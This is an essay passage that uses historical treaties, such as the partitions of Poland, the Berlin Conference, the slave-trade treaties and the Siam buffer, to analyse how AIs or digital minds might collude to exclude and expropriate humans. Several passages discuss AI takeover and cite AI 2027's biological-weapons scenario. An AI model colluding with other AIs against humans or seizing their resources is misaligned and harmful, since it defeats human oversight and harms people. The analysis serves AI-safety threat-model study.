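Nobody could say exactly where the line ran, because sailors had no reliable way to measure longitude. The treaty called for a joint expedition to mark it within ten months, but the expedition never sailed. The two crowns mostly kept the peace anyway. When Spanish ships reached the spice islands of present-day Indonesia by sailing west, the crowns argued over whose half the islands were in until 1529, when Portugal bought out Spain's claim for 350,000 ducats. An agreement to divide other people's land can evidently work with very poor verification if both sides gain enough from it.

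It is harder to say how much the treaty hurt the inhabitants. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires within about forty years, with help from the empires' local enemies, while epidemics killed much of the population. Portugal could hardly have armed the Aztecs in 1520, even without the treaty. In Brazil, however, Portugal did face a European rival after French colonists settled near present-day Rio de Janeiro in 1555. Local peoples at war with the Portuguese fought alongside the French until Portugal expelled the colonists in 1567.

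### Allies signed away

Most of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) nations fought for Britain in the American War of Independence, as did many Native nations further west. In the Treaty of Paris, which ended the war in September 1783, Britain gave the United States its claim to the land between the Appalachians and the Mississippi, from the Great Lakes to Florida. Native nations held most of that land, but none took part in the talks, and the treaty does not mention them. Haudenosaunee leaders told British officers that the king could not give away land he had never owned.

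American commissioners then treated the Haudenosaunee as a conquered people and demanded land in exchange for peace. Britain did not abandon its allies completely. It gave those who moved to Canada a large tract of land along the Grand River. It also kept its forts around the Great Lakes for another thirteen years, and its agents there supplied Native nations with food and weapons.

The lingering rivalry between Britain and the United States helped Native nations for a time. In 1791 an alliance of these nations destroyed an American army in the Ohio country, killing more than 600 soldiers. But when another American army defeated the alliance at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the commander of a nearby British fort shut its gates against the retreating warriors because he did not want a war with the United States. A few months later Britain agreed to give up its forts. In 1795 the alliance, with no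 outside power left to turn to, ceded most of present-day Ohio.

### The partition of a recognised state

Poland–Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe, with ambassadors, treaties and undisputed legal standing, yet Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it in three stages between 1772 and 1795.

The first partition of Poland was meant to avoid a war between Austria and Russia. Russia was making large gains against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed enough to consider fighting. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take Polish land, so that none gained too much relative to the others. Poland lost about 30% of its territory and over a third of its people. Its parliament had no say in the terms but had to ratify them in 1773 with foreign troops in the capital.

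Poland's leaders then did roughly what Kokotajlo's forecaster would have advised. They reformed the state, adopted a new constitution in 1791, and signed an alliance with Prussia against Russia. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and the following year it joined Russia in a second partition. After a Polish uprising failed, the three powers took the rest of the country in 1795. They later agreed never to use the name of the Kingdom of Poland.

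So great powers could exclude a people whose state they recognised and whose technology and culture were similar to their own. The Polish nobility lost their state, but they mostly kept their estates under foreign rule.

### Berlin

The Berlin Conference, which has come to stand for the colonial division of Africa, met from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists fourteen participants, including Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. No African ruler took part. The stated aim was free trade and shipping in the Congo River basin, where France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium had rival claims.

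Under the final text, a power that took new land on the African coast had to notify the others so that they could object. It also had to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade. According to a paper for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, these rules were meant to prevent future competition. They applied only to coasts. European powers later claimed land in the interior, often without showing that they occupied it, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*.

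The parties also tried to keep their wars out of the region. They promised to respect the neutrality of any colony in the Congo basin whose owner declared it neutral, and to help arrange such neutrality if the owner went to war. These clauses failed in 1914, when colonial armies fought one another in East Africa and Cameroon.

One article of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference* (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database), Article 6, was about Africans. It bound the powers to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", improve their moral and material well-being, and help suppress slavery. It set no penalty for a breach, and Africans had no way to bring a complaint.

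The conference recognised Leopold's private association as the government of the Congo, and he soon ruled it as the Congo Free State. His officials and the companies he granted concessions to forced villagers to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing or mutilating people whose villages did not collect enough. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths vary widely, but many run into the millions. Leopold gave up the colony only in 1908, after an international campaign, and it passed to Belgium rather than to the Congolese.

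The rubber concessions did lasting damage. People in the former concessions have considerably worse living conditions today than people in neighbouring areas, and their chiefs are less accountable, according to research by Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero summarised in *Historical legacies and contemporary development* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2017). People in the former concessions also trust one another more, perhaps because they have had to manage without good local institutions.

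The parties enforced the notification rule for their own sakes, but they had no such reason to enforce Article 6. If Germany made a false claim to a stretch of coast, France had a reason to object, whereas no government lost anything when Leopold's agents burned a village. Leopold's rubber monopoly was a breach that did hurt a party, because it shut out British merchants, and some of the eventual pressure on him came from them. A clause protecting humans in a treaty among digital minds would be in the same position as Article 6 unless each breach harmed at least one other party.

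### How the borders were really drawn

The Berlin conference divided much less of Africa than its reputation suggests. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (2024), Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet traced the history of all 107 borders between African territories on the map of 1960. The conference settled none of them except the Congo's, which later negotiators revised heavily. Half of the 107 did not exist in any form before 1891, and half did not reach their final form before 1908.

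| Year | Share of the interior that Europeans claimed | Borders that existed in some form | Borders in final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| 1895 | 58% | 55% | 25% |
| 1902 | 90% | 70% | 36% |

European powers divided Africa mostly through treaties between two powers at a time, such as those Britain signed with France in 1889, Germany in 1890 and Portugal in 1891. Paine and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem, in which the powers preferred many different divisions to war but had to settle on one. Rivers, lakes and the frontiers of African states gave negotiators lines that both sides could recognise.

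African frontiers mattered because the European powers accepted among themselves that a treaty with an African ruler gave the power that signed it a claim to everything that ruler governed. British agents signed fewer than one such treaty a year between 1808 and 1883, then an average of 59 a year over the next decade. Each power then had a reason to find out exactly how far the lands of the rulers who had signed with it extended, and to dispute the claims of rulers who had signed with another power.

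As a result, the borders are less arbitrary than most people think. Paine and colleagues found that older political frontiers, usually those of African states, directly affected 62% of the borders. The researchers also divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across. After allowing for geography and other factors, a square on the frontier of an African state had a 23.8% chance of containing a modern border, compared with 14.2% for other squares. A square wholly inside such a state had a 6.6% chance, compared with 16.0% elsewhere. Straight lines are the main feature of 37% of borders, mostly in deserts, though economists had put the figure as high as 80%.

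Some rulers influenced the result directly. When Britain and Belgium were dividing former German territory in 1922, Britain was to get a region that had belonged to Rwanda. The Rwandan king lobbied against this together with Belgian officials and the Catholic Church, and the two powers moved the border to return the region to Rwanda. The king succeeded partly because Belgium wanted the region for its own colony.

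But helping to decide where a border ran did not let African rulers decide who governed on each side. In the treaties of this period, they gave up control of their foreign affairs. France signed one with the state of Futa Jalon, in present-day Guinea, in 1881, and Portugal later recognised French rights there on the basis of that treaty. France had little presence in the country until it defeated Futa Jalon militarily in 1896. Until then, the treaty had served mainly as evidence of France's claim to show other Europeans. Humans should therefore consider whether a treaty with a digital mind is a sincere promise to them or a way for that digital mind to establish a claim to their land against its rivals.

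### What the borders did later

Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, measured the division's lasting effect on political violence. They laid modern borders over a map of more than 800 ethnic homelands from around the time of colonisation, and found that borders split 28% of the groups. They then compared violence in split and unsplit homelands, using records of more than 64,000 incidents between 1997 and 2013.

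African homelands split by colonial-era borders had about 57% more conflict incidents than other homelands, after accounting for differences such as malaria, diamonds and distance from the capital, according to the American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016). That is about as large as the effect of having oil. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou also report that about a third of split groups have taken part in an ethnic civil war since the early 1960s, compared with a fifth of other groups. National governments discriminate against 25% of split groups and 15% of the rest. One reason is that neighbouring governments arm split groups to destabilise each other, and each government then treats the group's members in its own country as a threat.

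The comparison is convincing only if split groups were otherwise like the rest. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked many characteristics and found differences only in homeland size and the presence of water. Paine and colleagues warn against treating African borders as random in general, though they don't dispute this result. Europeans usually kept African states whole and split peoples who had no central government, and the ethnic map that Michalopoulos and Papaioannou used is a poor guide to where the states were. If peoples without a state in 1880 are more prone to conflict today for other reasons, some of the 57% isn't due to the borders.

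The figure also measures only part of the harm. Nearly all the homelands in the comparison came under colonial rule, whether or not they were split, so the figure captures only the additional effect of being on a dividing line. It excludes the effect of the agreements that let Europeans rule both sides of that line.

### Why agreement made taking easier

A people facing two rival powers can offer its trade or warriors to whichever treats it better. Once the powers agree on who gets what, neither has a reason to accept the offer. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the possible effect.

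Suppose a territory is worth 100 units to its inhabitants and the same to each of two powers. If one power attacks while the other arms the inhabitants, the conquest costs the attacker 110 units, so it does better to stay at home. Now suppose the powers agree to take half each. Neither arms anyone, and each half costs only 15 units to conquer. Each power gains

50 − 15 = 35 units.

The inhabitants might try to buy peace, but they would have to offer the two powers at least 70 units of tribute. They can therefore keep at most 30, which is what the conquest would cost. In general,

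what the excluded can keep ≤ what it would cost to take everything from them.

The agreement reduces that cost from 110 to 30 without making either power stronger. For the same reason, humans could get only a limited amount by bargaining with AIs that can all leave together.

If this is right, excluded peoples should have done better when the powers quarrelled. Several cases fit. For decades before 1763, Native nations in the Great Lakes region traded with both France and Britain and received gifts from them. When France gave up its territory there after the Seven Years' War, the British commander cut back the gifts, and many of those nations went to war against British forts. In Europe, Napoleon defeated Prussia and set up a small Polish state in 1807. A century later, the First World War put the partitioning powers on opposite sides, and they began to compete for Polish support. Germany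 and Austria promised a Polish kingdom in 1916, hoping to recruit soldiers, and Poland regained its independence in 1918 after all three empires had collapsed.

Ethiopia also gained from rivalry among the European powers. They had assigned it to Italy's sphere, but Emperor Menelik II bought weapons from France, Russia and Italy itself, and defeated an Italian army in 1896. Italy, Britain and France then recognised Ethiopia's independence and negotiated borders with it. Taking part in these negotiations protected Ethiopia but not other peoples, and Ethiopia gained from the division of their land. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou note that Britain and France ceded it the Ogaden, a region whose people were overwhelmingly Somali, in return for help against Somali clans.

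Other cases fit this pattern badly, because conflict between the great powers did not help the excluded peoples either. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile and nearly started a war. The confrontation did not help the independent Sudanese state to the north, which a British-led army had destroyed a few weeks earlier. During the First World War, roughly 100,000 African porters died carrying supplies for the British army in East Africa. The victors then divided Germany's colonies among themselves instead of freeing them.

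Rivalry can also lead powers to take land. Paine and colleagues explain that until the early 1880s, officials in European capitals kept refusing requests to expand inland because they didn't want to pay for governing land of uncertain value. They changed their minds when they feared that a rival would shut them out. A power that had been content to trade on the coast could then annex the interior just to keep a rival from doing so.

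These tests support a narrower pattern than the one in Kokotajlo's comment. Excluded peoples gained from disputes between the powers when they could fight effectively or offer help that one side badly wanted. Otherwise the disputes did them little good and sometimes made things worse. Humans could use a rivalry between digital minds in this way only while humans still control something that could decide which side wins, such as power stations or armies.

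### How much the conquerors took

Guive Assadi, who argues that fear of being robbed next would deter AIs from robbing humans, thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Even the Mongols and the conquistadors let the people they conquered keep some of their property. Assadi also thinks the most thorough expropriations were often mistakes.

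The main example is the removal of the Cherokee. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to replace hunting with modern farming, which needs far less land, so that the United States could take the surplus land without ruining them. Assadi thinks this policy succeeded with the Cherokee. Andrew Jackson's government abandoned it in the 1830s and sent the Cherokee to present-day Oklahoma, which Assadi blames on racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. The removal also harmed Americans, because it gave other nations less reason to trust their offers, which made later wars worse.

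Assadi accepts that taking everything may have served the conquerors' interests in one case, Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had very simple technology when British colonists arrived around 1800. Assadi says the colonists had no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many Tasmanians in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died.

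Assadi concludes from these cases that AIs are more likely to expropriate humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly. The danger is smaller if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include people.

The Indian case supports the claim that conquest need not mean losing everything. But Britain had practical reasons for restraint, because it relied on Indian taxpayers, soldiers and princes to run the country. AIs that could do all the work themselves would have no such reason to leave humans their property.

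The Cherokee case fits Assadi's argument less well than it seems to. By the time of their removal, the Cherokee had signed treaties with the United States, adopted a written constitution, and won a case in its Supreme Court in 1832. The government removed about 16,000 of them anyway, and perhaps 4,000 died. Assadi is right that the United States lost some trust as a result, but it lost that trust among other Native nations. White landowners did not conclude that the government would take their farms next, and they kept investing. In terms of the earlier calculation, the probability that expropriation would spread to those who mattered to the economy was very low, because everyone could see which groups were excluded.

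Tasmania may not be a clear exception either. In the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded several Aboriginal groups to stop fighting and leave by making promises that the colony did not keep. The groups could negotiate but had no way to enforce what was agreed. Their descendants still live in Tasmania.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo admits to not being a historian and cautions that such cases prove nothing about AI, though they may be suggestive. The four agreements here were also selected for their bad outcomes, so they can't show how often powerful parties treat outsiders this way.

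In some ways, the position of humans looks worse than that of colonized peoples. Colonial rulers usually wanted the people as well as the land, because they needed them to grow crops, pay taxes and serve in the army. This gave the rulers a reason to keep most people alive, though in the Congo it was also a reason to use forced labour. Digital minds might want only the land and energy.

Agreements between states were also fragile. Prussia abandoned its Polish ally after two years, the neutrality of the Congo basin failed at its first serious test, and Poland regained independence after 123 years because the powers that had partitioned it went to war with one another. Digital minds that could verify each other's commitments, or that had merged, might never come into conflict. A people they excluded might then never get an opportunity like the one Poland had in 1918.

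Epidemics did much of the damage in the Americas, and no treaty caused them. Digital minds would have to cause a comparable collapse deliberately. They could do so, as the AI in *AI 2027* does with biological weapons, but a party to the agreement could oppose that decision.

Humans' biggest advantage over the excluded peoples is that they are making the other side. They train the first powerful AI systems, own the chips those systems run on, and could refuse to build more until they have terms they can check. No Native nation wrote the laws of Castile or chose what Portuguese captains would want. The Haudenosaunee learned the terms of the Treaty of Paris after Britain and the United States had agreed on them. Humans still have time to take part in the first agreements among digital minds, and to give some of those minds a reason to object if a later agreement leaves humans out.

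## Agreements among the powerful that protected people outside them

Powerful states have also made agreements that protected people who had no part in making them. In the nineteenth century, Britain signed treaties that let its navy free captives from other countries' slave ships, and Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of central Siam (present-day Thailand). After the First World War, the victors made the new League of Nations, a forerunner of the United Nations, responsible for protecting minorities in eastern Europe and the inhabitants of former German and Ottoman territories. Tens of thousands of people were freed under the slave-ship treaties, but some petitions to the League went unanswered.

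### Britain's treaties against the slave trade

In 1807, Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves. British ships had been carrying about half of the Africans taken across the Atlantic, but other countries' traders could take over the business. Britain had no right to search their ships in peacetime without their governments' consent.

In 1817 and 1818 Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands gave it. Britain paid Spain £400,000, and had already promised Portugal £300,000 and the cancellation of a £600,000 debt. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, describes how the treaties worked:

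1. A warship of either country could stop the other's merchant ships if its officers had good reason to suspect that there were slaves on board.
2. If they found slaves, they took the ship to a mixed court, which had one judge from each country.
3. If the judges disagreed, the court drew lots to decide which country's arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. Nobody could appeal.
4. If the court condemned the ship, it gave the captives certificates of freedom and auctioned the ship. The two governments shared the proceeds, and the crew that had made the capture usually got prize money.

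By Martinez's figures, the courts condemned 567 ships, released 56 and freed nearly 80,000 people. The court in Sierra Leone handled most of the cases, condemning 484 ships and freeing about 65,000 people. The official *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1848* gives a slightly higher count of 502 condemnations there.

Between 1830 and 1845, about 19% of known slaving voyages ended with a case in a mixed court. The true share was probably lower, because historians learned of many voyages from the courts' own records. Traders shipped around 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, and the courts freed only about 4% as many. The courts also condemned at least 225 ships that had not yet loaded any captives.

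Slave traders evaded the treaties by changing flags. In 1835 Spain agreed to let the courts condemn ships that carried shackles or slave decks but no slaves, and many traders switched to the Portuguese flag. Portugal's treaty also didn't cover the seas south of the equator. When a British ship captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 captives, the court in Rio de Janeiro refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, and the court in Sierra Leone had to release it because the British had captured it south of the equator. The ship then sailed back across the Atlantic with the captives still on board.

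The captives could not argue their own case. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* points out that the courts freed people because the navy had seized the ship lawfully, not because the captives had any rights. But officials in Cuba and Brazil hired out many of the freed people to masters who treated them much like slaves.

Britain eventually closed the gaps by force. It began seizing Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission in 1839, and Portugal accepted a stricter treaty three years later. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, after which Brazil enforced its own ban. The United States, whose flag slave traders had used for decades to avoid searches, agreed to mutual searches in 1862, and the trade to Cuba ended within a few years. Martinez concludes that neither the treaties nor the navy would have been enough alone.

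### What the campaign cost, and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. (The items they list add up to 1.95%.) Patrols, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, so the total depends on how much Britain would have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and use their labour.

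Competitors that kept importing slaves outgrew Britain's colonies, and Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. This was competitive erosion within one industry. But West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4% of Britain's national income, so Britain could lose that market and still have the strongest navy in the world. A burden of this size also erodes a norm slowly. If it reduced the growth of those who kept the norm by 1.8%, from 10% per period to 9.82%, those who dropped it would need about 2,800 periods to go from a 1% share to half.

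Kaufmann and Pape looked for a hidden material benefit and found none. The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). Many believed that slavery was part of a wider corruption of English life, and that God would punish the whole nation for it. They cared about the captives, but they were willing to sacrifice so much because they feared for their own country.

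The Dissenters were always a minority, but they made up about 21% of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. The two main parties were usually only 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so both needed the Dissenters' votes. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who don't share a moral cause support it to win over people who do. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols. The study also found that members voted to keep the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

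This support had limits. In 1846 Parliament removed the extra duty on foreign sugar, which made sugar cheaper for British consumers and increased the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Four years later, the House of Commons voted by 232 to 154 to keep the patrols trying to stop the resulting trade.

Spain and Portugal took Britain's money and then did little to stop their slave traders. This also complicates the earlier calculation, in which a party that cares about humans pays indifferent parties to protect them. The paying party would need some way to withhold payment or punish a breach.

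### A buffer between two empires

By 1893 Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina. France wanted the Siamese land east of the Mekong River. Siam had offered Britain a treaty in which Siam would cede no land without British approval and Britain would defend Siam. Britain refused, and advised Siam to give France what it wanted "and save the rest". In July French gunboats sailed up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up the east bank of the Mekong, which makes up most of present-day Laos.

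Britain then began to worry about how much further France would go. According to *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970), British ministers didn't want a French army on the border of their Indian empire and feared French tariffs would destroy Britain's near-monopoly of Siamese trade.

In January 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send armed forces into the basin of the Menam, the river that runs through Bangkok, or seek special privileges there. They also promised not to help any third power do so, according to the text the American ambassador in Paris sent home in *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*. They negotiated this without the Siamese government. In a published letter, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, the British prime minister said Britain had picked this area because of its commercial interests,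 and insisted that Siam's title to the rest of its land was just as good.

The Siamese tested that assurance within weeks by advertising in English newspapers for British officials to work in their eastern provinces, near the French. The Foreign Office forbade it. Salisbury had privately accepted that neither power would encourage its subjects' ventures in the parts of Siam next to the other's possessions.

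Siamese diplomacy mattered mostly because Britain feared that Siam might turn to France. In 1894 a British diplomat reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating a French protectorate. The report alarmed the British foreign secretary, who reconsidered the whole policy and decided that a joint guarantee would be best. Jeshurun thinks such pressure contributed to Britain's decision the next year to occupy a disputed town on the upper Mekong as a bargaining counter. But Siam's envoys never got the alliance they asked for, or a guarantee of the whole kingdom. Jeshurun adds that Thai archives might reveal more about what they achieved.

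The land outside the Menam basin was much less safe. In 1904 Britain and France confirmed their promises and recognised British influence to the west of the basin and French influence to the east, according to FCDO's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam* (1905). Siam gave Battambang and Siem Reap to French-ruled Cambodia in 1907, according to Country Studies. The people of four Malay states had no say in 1909 when Siam transferred its rights over those states to Britain. *The Anglo Siamese Negotiations 1900 1909* reports that, in return, Britain gave up its legal jurisdiction over British subjects in Siam and lent Siam £4 million.

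The buffer survived because a shared border would have been a burden to both empires. Suppose the Menam basin was worth 50 units and each power could take half, but would then have to spend 30 units guarding its new frontier against the other. Each would end up with

25 − 30 = −5 units,

so both would do better to leave the basin alone. If the two powers could have verified each other's peaceful intentions, guarding the frontier might have taken only 5 units, and each would have gained 20 by dividing the basin. Digital minds that could make reliable commitments to one another would therefore have less use for a human buffer between them.

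### Minorities and mandates under the League

In 1919 the victors of the First World War required Poland to sign a treaty guaranteeing its minorities equality before the law, freedom of religion and, in some areas, schools in their own languages. About a third of Poland's people belonged to minorities. Other new, enlarged or defeated states accepted similar obligations. The Council of the League of Nations, which included the great powers, was supposed to enforce them.

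Anyone could send the League a petition, including members of the minority, but petitioners had little control over what happened next:

1. The League's staff rejected petitions that were anonymous, used violent language or called for secession.
2. The accused government had a chance to reply.
3. A committee, usually of three Council members, studied the case in private and often tried to reach a settlement with the government.
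4. If that failed, a member of the Council could put the case on its agenda. The petitioner could not.

The League received nearly 900 petitions between 1920 and 1939. Its staff rejected almost half, and only a few percent reached the Council's formal agenda. Private negotiations won some concessions that these figures don't capture, but petitioners often never learned what happened to their complaints.

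Minorities had a better chance of protection when a member of the League of Nations Council took up their case. In the autumn of 1930, Polish nationalists attacked Germans in Upper Silesia, and Polish troops and police carried out reprisals against Ukrainian villages in the southeast. Germany, which had a seat on the Council, raised the first case, and within months the Council found that Poland had broken its obligations. The Ukrainians had no state to speak for them, and they waited until 1932 for a report that expressed regret but found no policy of persecution.

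A separate German–Polish convention gave individuals in Upper Silesia a stronger right to complain, allowing them to take cases directly to the Council. In May 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish employee who had lost his job in the German part of the region, used this right to challenge the new Nazi laws. Germany was not yet ready to defy the League openly, so it suspended its anti-Jewish laws there. Jews in the region kept their legal equality until the convention expired in July 1937, when the Nazi government extended its laws to them.

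In September 1934 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League that Poland would no longer cooperate in monitoring its treatment of minorities until every country accepted the same obligations. His complaint was fair, since Britain and France had accepted no such obligations for their own minorities. Both countries objected that Poland could not release itself from a treaty, but neither took action. The number of petitions to the League fell from about 200 in its busiest year, 1930–31, to a handful in 1938–39.

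The League also supervised the mandates, former German and Ottoman territories that the victors governed on its behalf. Each ruling power sent annual reports to a commission of experts, most of whom came from countries with colonies. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission did not visit the territories or hear petitioners in person. When nearly 8,000 Samoan men signed a petition against New Zealand's rule in 1928, the commission sided with New Zealand.

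The commission was firmer about ownership. It objected when South Africa claimed sovereignty over South West Africa (now Namibia), and the territory's separate status later gave the United Nations grounds to oppose annexation. But South Africa continued to rule it until 1990.

### Which features went with protection

| | Did a power care or gain? | Were breaches visible? | Could the protected complain? | Did anyone enforce it? | What did protection cost? |
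|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave-trade treaties | Britain cared | Partly, because ships changed flags | No | Yes, mainly the British navy | About 1.8% of Britain's income |
| Central Siam | Britain and France both gained | Yes | Yes, but with little effect | Yes, each power deterred the other | Little |
| Minority treaties | Sometimes, as with Germany | Often | Yes, by petition | Rarely | Little for the great powers |
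| Mandates | Mostly over ownership and trade | Partly, through the rulers' own reports | Yes, through their rulers | Rarely | Little for the other powers |

Protection was strongest where a powerful state had its own reason to act and the means to act. Britain had a moral and political reason to stop slave ships, and it would have lost trade and security if France had marched on Bangkok. At first, no powerful state had both the reason and the means to enforce the promise to Africans in the Berlin agreement of 1885.

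A right to complain achieved little by itself. Most minority petitions failed, while the courts freed tens of thousands of captives from slave ships, who had no right to complain. Bernheim's petition succeeded because he could reach the Council directly and Germany still cared about the Council's opinion. Visibility wasn't enough either, since Beck announced Poland's refusal in front of the whole League.

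The great powers could have enforced the minority treaties for far less than Britain spent suppressing the slave trade. They chose not to, partly because they wanted Poland as an ally or a barrier against Germany and the Soviet Union. Digital minds might likewise fail to protect humans if doing so meant quarrelling with a useful partner, even if it took very few resources.

Four cases can't establish which of these features matters most. Even if each of the five were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover at most four. Britain took part in all four cases, so some of the pattern may reflect British politics or naval power. Caring and enforcing are also hard to separate, because historians judge how much a government cared partly by what it did.

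These agreements also succeeded only in part. The slave trade continued for sixty years after Britain's ban, and Siam kept its independence but lost Laos. Some of the protection later helped conquest, since the West African bases Britain acquired for its slave-trade patrols became entry points when Europeans divided the continent.

The campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that a powerful party will make large sacrifices for outsiders, but it may be a rare exception. Kaufmann and Pape know of no other clear case of a state sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad.
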